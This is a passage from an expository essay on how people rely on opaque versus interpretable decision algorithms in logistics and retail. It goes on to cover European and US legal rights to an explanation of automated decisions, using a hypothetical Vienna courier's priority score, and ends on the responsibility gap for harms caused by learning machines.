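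When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and did better with them. Brown reports that overruling the readable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue. Brown gives no figures, so we cannot tell whether the loss was large enough to matter much to the company.

To find out why this happened, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two developers of the algorithms. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". When the readable model suggested something surprising, allocators looked for the cause, made up an explanation that connected the inputs with the result, and overruled the model on that basis.

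Suppose a shop sold 4, 6 and 10 bags in the last three weeks, and the model's weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The recommendation is 0.8 + 1.8 + 5 = 7.6, or about 8 bags. An allocator can see that last week's 10 sales account for most of it. She remembers that a coach party visited the town, decides that the 10 was a fluke and sends 5 bags. She may be right, but sales vary for many reasons, and she could find a plausible explanation for nearly any number. If the opaque model recommends 8, she can't see which week's sales account for most of it, so she has no particular week to dismiss as a fluke.

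The other explanation is what DeStefano and colleagues call "social proofing". Respected peers of the allocators had helped develop and test the opaque model, so allocators who could not judge its recommendations themselves could at least rely on the opinion of people who knew the job.

### What the Tapestry result can show

The two models differed in their inputs as well as their readability. One used five times as many weeks of sales as the other, a moving average, and also accounted for promotions and holidays. An allocator who knows that the moving average omits next week's promotion has a good reason to change its recommendation, but less reason to change one that already includes the promotion. Some of the difference in acceptance may therefore reflect sensible judgments about the inputs.

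DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing at a similar level. If so, the opaque model's advantage did not come simply from better recommendations. But models with the same average accuracy can fail at different times. A moving average is likely to fail around promotions, when allocators are most inclined to override it, while the other model may fail in weeks that look ordinary. Allocators would then face a different task with each model when deciding whether to override it.

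The models also differed in whether colleagues had been involved, and the researchers attribute the result to the combination of peer involvement and opacity. To separate these factors, a company could use a single model for everyone, show its formula to half of the allocators, and tell half of each group that colleagues had helped to build it. Comparing the four groups would show how much each factor matters. The original experiment is good evidence that people can accept an opaque model more readily than a readable one, but it only weakly supports opacity as the reason.

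Other experiments support the view that human involvement has a separate effect. Greiner and colleagues, in an experiment described in the special issue, asked people to estimate Airbnb prices. Participants relied more on an algorithm's advice when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise, and the effect was strongest among those on fixed pay. Xu and colleagues tested a logistics dispatcher's voice chatbot on more than 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers engaged less when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, but the drop was smaller when it used interjections and filler words. Since filler words do not make advice more reliable, people's willingness to engage can depend on features unrelated to reliability.

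### Identical predictions, with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) avoided the main problem with the Tapestry comparison. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either a few features of the apartment or a larger number. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw a black box. The models all made the same predictions, so a difference in behaviour could not come from the quality of the advice.

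People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

A readable tool that is less accurate can lead to better decisions overall only if its users catch enough of its errors, and here seeing the formula made users worse at catching them. A doctor who has used a simple rule for years may still do better.

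Being able to follow the model led people at Tapestry to reject too many of its recommendations, and led people in the apartment experiment to overlook mistakes they should have corrected. Tapestry's allocators know their products and can easily think of reasons to disagree, whereas participants seeing a formula for the first time may be busy trying to understand it. This might explain the difference, but it is only a guess, because the studies also used different tasks and models.

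### Watching a solver improve

Delivery-planning software can show its search as it moves from a poor plan to better ones, though it does not usually show a formula. Liu and colleagues at Monash University in Australia tested whether watching this search helps people judge the software.

Their 28 participants looked at plans for electricians who had to visit customers within set times and drive as little as possible. Half had some experience with optimisation or vehicle routing. One of the two solvers gave the best plan the researchers had found in up to 30 minutes of computing, and the other gave plans that were 30% longer. Participants saw each solver with and without a display of its progress, which replayed the improving plans above a line chart of the falling distance. They rated the plans and the solver on scales from 1 to 7.

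The display raised trust in the poor solver but did not significantly raise trust in the good one. Without it, 5 of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one, compared with 13 when both solvers had it. People with experience were misled about as often as people without. One participant described the line as "clearly dropping down, which convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly".

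People could not have told which solver was better from the slope of that line, because the researchers had rescaled the chart to make the slope similar every time. They did this because people in pilot tests had judged solvers by how steeply the line fell. A real product might show a more informative chart, but any solver that keeps only its improvements will produce a falling line, even if it stops far from the best plan.

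Some participants also seem to have trusted the poor solver more while recognising that its plans were worse. With the display, 13 trusted it more, but only six rated its plans at least as good as the good solver's, so at least seven trusted it more despite rating its plans lower.

### Trying to beat the plan

In another experiment, with 30 participants, Liu and colleagues let some participants change the plans. They also added a solver whose plans were 15% longer than the best. Ten participants could only look at the plans. Another ten could drag customers to a different place in the order or to a different electrician, and see the new distance at once. The last ten could also press a button that found the best order of visits for one electrician.

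Five of the ten people who could only look trusted the 15% solver more than the good one, but none of those with the button did. If the tools made no difference, a split this lopsided in this direction would happen about one time in 60. Trust in the good solver was also higher with the button than without any editing.

Participants seem to have learned from whether their changes helped. With the button, they improved about three out of six plans from the 15% solver and five out of six from the 30% solver, but only one person improved a plan from the good solver. Without the button, people who edited by hand improved an average of 2.4 out of six plans from the 15% solver, 3.6 from the 30% solver, and none from the good one.

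They could find evidence of a poor plan without finding the best one. Suppose the best plan is 100 km long and the poor solver's is 130 km. Participants with the button improved the poor solver's plans by 10.5% on average, which would bring this one down to about 116 km. That is still far too long, but someone who can shorten a plan by 14 km in a few minutes has good evidence that the solver missed something. Failing to improve a plan is weaker evidence that the plan is good, because even a bad plan may not get shorter with any of the small changes a person thinks of.

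Non-experts spent significantly longer on the plans when they could edit them. Editing works best when people agree on what makes a plan better, as they do when the aim is to drive less. If a plan has to balance distance, fairness and overtime, a participant can reduce the distance and still not know whether the plan has improved.

The participants had nothing at stake and did not have to decide whether to send out the electricians, so the experiments measured trust rather than reliance. The special issue includes one encouraging case from practice. Lian and colleagues gave officials in San Francisco's school district a tool for exploring thousands of near-optimal timetables, and the district adopted new school hours that save $5 million a year. Because there was no comparison group, it is unclear how much the tool contributed to the officials' acceptance of the new hours.

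### What planners ask for

People who will have to work with an optimiser often want to know more about it. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions for smart production*, questioned all 11 production planners in a team at a large manufacturing company. The planners correct a simple program's plans by hand every day, and the company intends to replace that program with a more powerful one. Five of them expected such systems to threaten their own jobs in the medium term, but all 11 thought AI would help protect their site against competitors.

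The planners wanted explanations of the assumptions behind a plan, the general method, whether the plan was valid, how well it would perform, and which parts of the range of possible plans the program had explored. This is useful for designers, but it shows what people want to know, not what would help them decide. Information about the search resembles the display that led Monash's participants to overrate a poor solver, so it could make planners feel better informed while making their judgments worse.

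Checking the assumptions seems more promising. Heider and colleagues point out that the company's databases are incomplete, so an assumption that usually holds may be false on a given day. A planner who knows that a machine is out of order can correct a plan that assumes it is running, even if she does not know how the program searches.

### Packers who take a bigger box

Workers may change a recommendation because they have information the algorithm lacks, or because they want to avoid an awkward job. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found both reasons at the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm there, which is designed to minimize empty space, tells packers which box to use and in what order to put the items in. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this made packing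 slower.

The researchers distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In "information deviations", workers use information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. A packer might notice, for example, that a coat folds much smaller than its listed size. In "complexity deviations", the instructions are too hard or unpleasant to carry out exactly. Six items may fit a small box in only one arrangement, and a packer who cannot find it takes a larger box and starts again.

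Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm rather than trying to explain it to the packers. Their new version predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021), the accepted version, reports that switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages. A later record of the same paper (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives slightly different rates of 30.1% and 24.5%. In both versions, the average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

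The drop in switching is partly expected, since packers have less reason to change instructions that already match their habits. The time saved is better evidence that the new instructions were an improvement, although larger boxes use more cardboard and take up more space in a van, which offsets some of the benefit. UPS similarly changed ORION to suit its drivers.

Departures of this kind are weak evidence about trust. A packer may believe that the items will fit in the smaller box but not want to spend two minutes fitting them in. Effort also matters in hotels, according to a paper in the special issue. Managers had useful information that a pricing algorithm lacked, but they changed prices too seldom, and the hotels would have earned more by leaving pricing entirely to the algorithm. Warehouse workers also do not always object to algorithms. Bai and colleagues found that people who collect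 items at an Alibaba warehouse thought an algorithm assigned work more fairly than a person did.

### When changing the recommendation pays

The evidence on managers who override stock-ordering systems is mixed. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about a field experiment, describes store managers who put off ordering when the system told them to order and rushed to order when it did not. The abstract links this behaviour to behavioural biases. But Kesavan and colleagues, whose large field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops is summarised in the special issue, found that human adjustments raised profits by 4.92% on average.

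The people at the car-parts chain changed the forecast that went into the algorithm rather than the order it produced. If the forecast was 10 brake discs and someone expected to sell 14, they could enter 14, and the algorithm would calculate the order from that number, the stock on the shelf and the delivery time. The adjustments helped most for parts with a high profit margin, a short sales history or a large supplier. Human judgment is obviously useful when the sales history is short, because the algorithm has little to learn from.

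Knowing when to intervene is difficult. In three experiments on forecasting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues studied what they call *naive advice weighting*. People tend to combine their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they have special information. Here is what happens to a manager who always takes the average of the two:

| Situation | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's own forecast | Average | Actual sales |
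|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concert next door that only the manager knows about | 100 | 160 | 130 | 160 |
| An ordinary week | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 |

The manager orders 30 items too few in the week of the concert because she gives the algorithm too much weight, and 20 too many in the ordinary week because she gives it too little. The same habit causes both errors, so urging her to trust the algorithm more, or less, would help in one week and do harm in the other.

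According to the special issue, telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced this mistake. If local events are not on the list, the manager has a reason to adjust the forecast for a concert, but if they are, she should be more careful, because the forecast of 100 may already include the concert's effect. People can be given this list even when nobody can follow the model's computation, because it does not explain how the model reaches its forecast.

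Tapestry's allocators could have known the moving average's inputs too, but they still overruled it too often. People who see a formula may argue with each number, while people who see only a list of its inputs may mainly ask what is missing. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same recommendations but showing some people the list and others the full formula.

### Finding out who is better

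There are often more effective ways to change how much people rely on a system than explaining it. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 744 workers and 754 managers, making a hiring algorithm more transparent had little effect on whether people chose it. Telling managers how well they had done at hiring raised the share who handed the decision to the algorithm from 34% to 50%. Many had overestimated their own performance, which an explanation of the algorithm would not have corrected.

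*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports that information about how well an algorithm performed helped people adopt it when ordering inventory. The weakest managers benefited most, presumably because they had the most to gain from following the algorithm.

People may learn less from experience alone. Liu and colleagues (not the Monash team) studied drivers at a large ride-hailing company that had begun recommending where to wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of a place or with what other drivers were doing. Both are reasonable to consider, but a driver who never goes to the recommended place cannot learn whether it would have been better.

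De Véricourt and Gurkan built a mathematical model of high-stakes decisions made with a machine's advice, such as medical diagnosis. In their model, the decision maker often sees the outcome of only the chosen option, and so may never be sure how good the machine is. A dispatcher who changes a van's route has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the van returns at four o'clock, she does not know when it would have returned on the original route.

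People find it hard to improve on good software. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people and AI together often do worse than the AI would alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People may still do better with AI than without it. For example, a person who is right in 70% of cases may reach 85% with help from software that is right in 90%, which is a large improvement but still worse than the software alone.

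When there are only two options, a person and the software together do better than the software alone only if more than half of the person's rejections are right. Depot A rejected 15 recommendations and was right about five of them, so it ended up with 75 good routes instead of 80. Depot B also rejected 15 and was right about all of them.

Wang and colleagues ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Its four versions differed in how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In every version, including those without reasons, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The improvement was greatest when the evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and used them to decide which recommendations to overrule.

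A dispatcher still cannot easily tell how many of her changes to the software's routes are right. A depot could record each route she would change, toss a coin to choose between her version and the software's, and compare the results after a few hundred rounds.

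## What explanation does the law require?

Suppose a courier in Vienna delivers meals for an app, and her work drops from about 40 jobs a week in May to 25 in June. Nobody at the company chose to give her less work. Every Monday a neural network gives each courier a priority score, and couriers with at least 75 points pick their hours first. Her score has fallen below 75, so the busy evenings are taken before she can choose. At €5 a job she is losing about €75 a week, and she asks the company why.

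The explanation someone can legally demand depends on the country they work in, who built the system and whether a person had any real influence on the result. In Vienna, their best chance of getting one is under a data protection law, although the two relevant articles do not contain the word "explanation".

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it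 must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 lets people ask what a company does with their data. A company that makes decisions covered by Article 22 must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of its preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained, only a right to a general description of the system. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision.

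For the courier, a general description might be "the score reflects reliability and availability". An explanation would identify which of her own data kept her score below 75.

### Whose decision is a score?

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. In the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

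The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because the agency would have decided nothing and the lender generally would not have known how the score came about.

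The same reasoning would probably apply if the courier's company bought its priority scores from a software vendor and a dispatcher approved the results. The court did not say how often the dispatcher would have to depart from the scores before the scores no longer counted as decisions. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains, so one of the three exceptions must cover the company from the start.

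### Why a formula is not enough

Just over a year later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a company has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked about it, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested that her credit was very good.

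An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The company would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU settled the old dispute by finding a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, and it chose a different standard from the expert's. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company may not withhold an explanation because its system is complex. The court suggested that a company could, for example, tell people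 how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

Suppose for a moment that the courier's score came from a simple formula:

score = 0.5 × % of offers accepted + 0.3 × % of deliveries on time + 0.2 × % of busy evenings worked

She accepted 60% of offers, delivered 95% of orders on time and worked half of the busy evenings, so her score was 30 + 28.5 + 10 = 68.5. Accepting 73% of offers would have raised it to exactly 75, while delivering every order on time would have raised it only to 70. She can learn more from these two facts than most people would from the formula, and they give her something to dispute. If she turned down offers during a week of flu, and her acceptance rate without that week was 75%, her score should have been 76.

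With a neural network, the company has no such formula to send, but it can still raise her acceptance rate in the data, run the network again and report the new score. It can do this without knowing what any of the network's parameters mean. The law therefore does not forbid opaque models, and their owners can usually supply the explanation it requires.

This becomes harder if the top 20 couriers choose first, instead of everyone above 75. Whether a higher acceptance rate would have helped then depends on other couriers' scores, which are their personal data. The CJEU treated such data and trade secrets the same way. A company that wants to withhold either must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business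 secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers had been using the GDPR in this way for some years. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain a fully automated decision about deductions from a driver's pay. This appears to have been the first such order in Europe (EU Law Analysis, 2021). But the court did not think that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected drivers significantly enough to require an explanation.

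The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further on 4 April 2023. It recognised a right to information about the logic of systems that match drivers with passengers, detect fraud and set prices, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. In the Ola case, the drivers had asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys.

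The ruling on matching is closest to the courier's situation. A company could argue that no single match is a significant decision, because losing one fare makes little difference to a driver. But together the matches make up the driver's income, just as the courier's 15 missing jobs a week add up to €75.

Companies can also argue that a person was involved, since Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary describes another of the cases, in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact. Uber said that employees had reviewed the fraud cases, but the appeal court regarded their part as little more than symbolic. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement must include. A dispatcher who approves 300 priority scores in two hours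 has an average of 24 seconds for each, and would probably not count as genuinely involved either.

The appeal court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). But in October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

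### Foodinho and Deliveroo in Italy

Couriers don't always have to sue, because regulators can investigate companies too. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated two food delivery companies. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho gave each of its roughly 19,000 riders an "excellence score", and riders with high scores could book their hours first. The Garante found that the company had not properly told riders how the system worked, had not ensured that its results were accurate and fair, and had no procedure for riders to reach a human or contest a decision.

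In July 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million for how it handled the data of about 8,000 riders. The company had not been transparent enough about the systems that assigned orders and shifts, and it had collected far more data than it needed, including each rider's location every 12 seconds.

In December 2020, a court in Bologna found Deliveroo's ranking of riders discriminatory. The ranking counted late cancellations against riders whatever the reason, so those who missed a shift because of illness or a strike also lost priority. The method was easy to explain once the company had to defend it. The riders' difficulty was that it had been kept secret, so research on interpreting neural networks would not have helped them.

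The Garante fined Foodinho a further time, €5 million, in November 2024, more than three years after the first fine. The investigation began after a rider died in a road accident and the company's system sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account. The Garante again found fault with the excellence score and the automatic assignment of orders. Fines of this size evidently do not guarantee that a company will change its system.

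### Proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that may weaken the drivers' main tool. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* marks these changes in the text of the regulation. One would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. At present the courier can object that scoring by software is not necessary, because a person could assign the hours. Under the proposal, that objection would no longer defeat the company's argument.

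The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April compromise for the member states, kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions but moved the same loosening into a recital. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). None of this is law yet. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

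The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warns that the Commission's proposal could make automated decisions the default in areas such as employment. It also objects to a change that would let companies refuse or charge for an Article 15 request because it was not exclusively about data protection. A courier who wants her evenings back also has another reason for asking, as did the drivers in Amsterdam. The April compromise instead makes abusive intention the ground for refusal, which would be harder for a company to claim in her case.

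### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these, including systems intended to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. The courier's priority score fits both descriptions.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law called the AI Omnibus. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the member states gave the law final approval on 29 June. It is part of the same package as the GDPR changes, but Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* shows that only the AI part has passed. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III,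 which cover the courier's case, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

| Article | What it requires | Starts for systems that allocate work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker designs the system so that the employer can interpret its output, and supplies instructions on its accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
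| 86 | The employer explains the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person affected | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 |

The date for Article 86 is less certain than the others. The Commission's draft postponed the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the duties of makers and employers, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the draft did not change its original date. Even if the right formally applies already, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk has been postponed.

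Only Article 86 entitles the courier herself to an explanation. Article 13 requires the vendor to give her employer instructions, but these must include information for explaining the system's output only "where applicable", so a vendor with little such information may still comply.

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it applies only if the decision significantly affects the courier in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR has provided that right for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 will matter most when a dispatcher makes the final choice.

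A plain route planner is probably not on the list. ORION, in the version its developers described, put the stops in order but did not evaluate the driver. Software that only follows rules written by people may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the ability to infer how to produce an output. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some mathematical optimisation programs.

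A small change can put the planner on the list. If the company replaces the formula "minutes = 2.76 × parcels" with one that learns a separate number for each driver, and then gives the heaviest rounds to the fastest drivers, the software is allocating tasks by individual behaviour. If the software reports drivers who depart from the suggested order of stops, that could count as monitoring their performance, even if the route depends only on the map.

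### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, would help the courier most. It applies to people who find work through digital platforms, and its rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive bans dismissal by algorithm, makes platforms explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers, and prohibits them from tracking off-duty workers or predicting who will join a union.

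Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers, without being asked, which kinds of decisions its systems make or support, and the main parameters and their weight. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, including decisions about their access to jobs. They can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to explain it. If they ask for a review of certain serious decisions, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

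Because the directive includes the words "or supported", the courier need not argue about whether a dispatcher's 24 seconds were genuine. She would still have to show that she works for a platform as the directive defines it. A driver employed by an ordinary parcel company may have to rely only on the GDPR and, later, the AI Act.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and few did. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), as did Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. After the deadline, Stawiska (2026) put the number at four out of 27 in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. A Hungarian report on the same count, 444's *Csak négy ország tett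 eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), lists Lithuania as the fourth and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

Austria is not among the four. An EU directive binds governments, and a person generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. Austrian courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but for now the courier in Vienna must rely mainly on the GDPR. A courier in Milan can do more. The Commission can take late governments to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany paid €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing another directive.

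Even a national law may not help much if it is badly written. In a manual for its members, the European Trade Union Confederation warns of "empty rights on paper" (ETUC, 2026).

### Reasons for borrowers in the United States

If the courier worked in Chicago, no federal law would give her a general right to ask why a system offered her fewer jobs. American law requires reasons only for particular kinds of decisions, and the rules are most developed for credit.

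Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

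The commentary even describes two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average of people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. The two can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
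| Years at address | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 28 | 30 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points on years at address when she is compared with those who just passed, and 25 points on income when she is compared with everyone. The lender may use either method, and both describe the same score correctly. But both work only if each factor has its own points. Factors that interact in a neural network don't, so the lender needs an attribution method to assign points to them, which raises the same difficulties as rain and rush hour did in the delivery example.

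For workers, the nearest equivalent in American law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An employer who uses a report from an outside agency must show it to the worker before acting against her because of it. The notice that follows must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it, which is nearly the position SCHUFA took. These rules do not cover an employer who builds its own scoring model.

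In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance saying that the Act could cover algorithmic scores that outside companies sell to employers for judging workers. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act did not change, so a worker can still make the same argument in court, but without the regulator's support. The duties on lenders are more secure because they come from a statute and a regulation.

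California is an exception to the American pattern. In 2025, its privacy agency adopted regulations covering software that replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in important decisions, including how work is allocated to employees. From January 2027, people can ask how such software used their data and what the result was.

### Does the explanation have to match the computation?

The judgment in CK's case comes close to requiring faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and if its real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, it must explain the difference. A plausible explanation unrelated to the result would break this rule. An American lender would similarly break American law if its notice named a factor it had never scored.

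One argument against requiring this much is that when people make decisions, courts mostly ask whether the stated reasons justify them, and do not try to find out what those people were thinking. But the company will run the same network again next Monday. If the company tells the courier that her acceptance rate was the problem when the network hardly uses that rate, she will take jobs she does not want and still lose her evenings.

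An explanation also has to be short, so it cannot describe everything the network did. Suppose the company blames a low acceptance rate for her score of 68. Raising the rate from 60% to 90% in the data and rerunning the network gives 70, whereas changing only her home district gives 77. The courier's acceptance rate is low and the network does use it, but the explanation leaves out her district, which would have made the difference. The CJEU says that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, so the company would at least have to mention the district.

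Suppose the higher acceptance rate gives 76 and the other district gives 77. Either change would have got her the early booking, so a company that prefers not to discuss districts can truthfully report only the effect of a higher acceptance rate. The judgment does not say which changes a company must report. It also does not help a court when two attribution methods disagree, as Afifi's did over deadlines and loads.

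The courier could not find any of this out herself, because she cannot run the network. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow a person to check that the decision was based on it. The CJEU replied that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15. The courier could use that right to learn whether 60% was the correct figure, but not whether the network used it. To test that, an authority or a court would have to get access to the system, change the figure and see whether the result changed.

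## Who answers for harm when no one can explain the decision?

The courier in Vienna lost income because of a score that nobody could interpret. An opaque plan can also contribute to an injury. Suppose a parcel company buys a neural planner from a vendor. One icy morning, the planner allows 20 minutes for a stretch of road that takes 35 in such weather. A dispatcher approves the route along with 39 others, the driver hurries to stay on schedule, and the van hits a cyclist.

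The driver was going too fast and is partly to blame, but neither he nor the dispatcher chose the 20 minutes. The vendor's engineers built the network but cannot explain why it produced that figure.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. With older machines, it depends on whether the machine behaved as its manual describes. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His argument that learning machines are different has five steps:

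1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, because its behaviour comes from training and experience.
3. Its users cannot predict this either, because no manual can list everything the machine will do.
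4. So if the machine causes harm, it may be unfair to hold either its makers or its users responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that there is a growing class of harms for which nobody is responsible. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child.

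The second step is weaker for many systems now in use. Matthias's lift and dog keep learning after the sale, but the parameters of a routing network normally stay fixed until the next update, so the vendor can test the exact version it sells. Matthias does not think test results answer the question, because a good average does not rule out a particular error.

Releasing or using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. A driver who chooses to risk driving on worn tyres is responsible if he skids, even though he didn't know on which bend it would happen. Similarly, a vendor that never tested its planner on icy roads is responsible for selling it to customers who drive in winter.

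Matthias touches on this reply in his footnotes. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may be no safer system to choose. This concedes a good deal, because the injured cyclist will want to know whether somebody should have tested the planner, warned its users or kept it off icy roads, even if she does not care why the network arrived at 20 minutes.

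The reply does not cover every case. If the vendor tested the planner thoroughly in winter, the company used it as instructed and a very rare failure still occurred, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Matthias compares such cases to the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Many accidents without learning machines are also like this.

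Responsibility can also be so divided that nobody accepts it. The vendor may have assumed that dispatchers would check the routes, while the company assumed that the vendor had tested them. De Laat cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's old warning that computer systems pass through "many hands", which makes it hard to find out who should answer for them.

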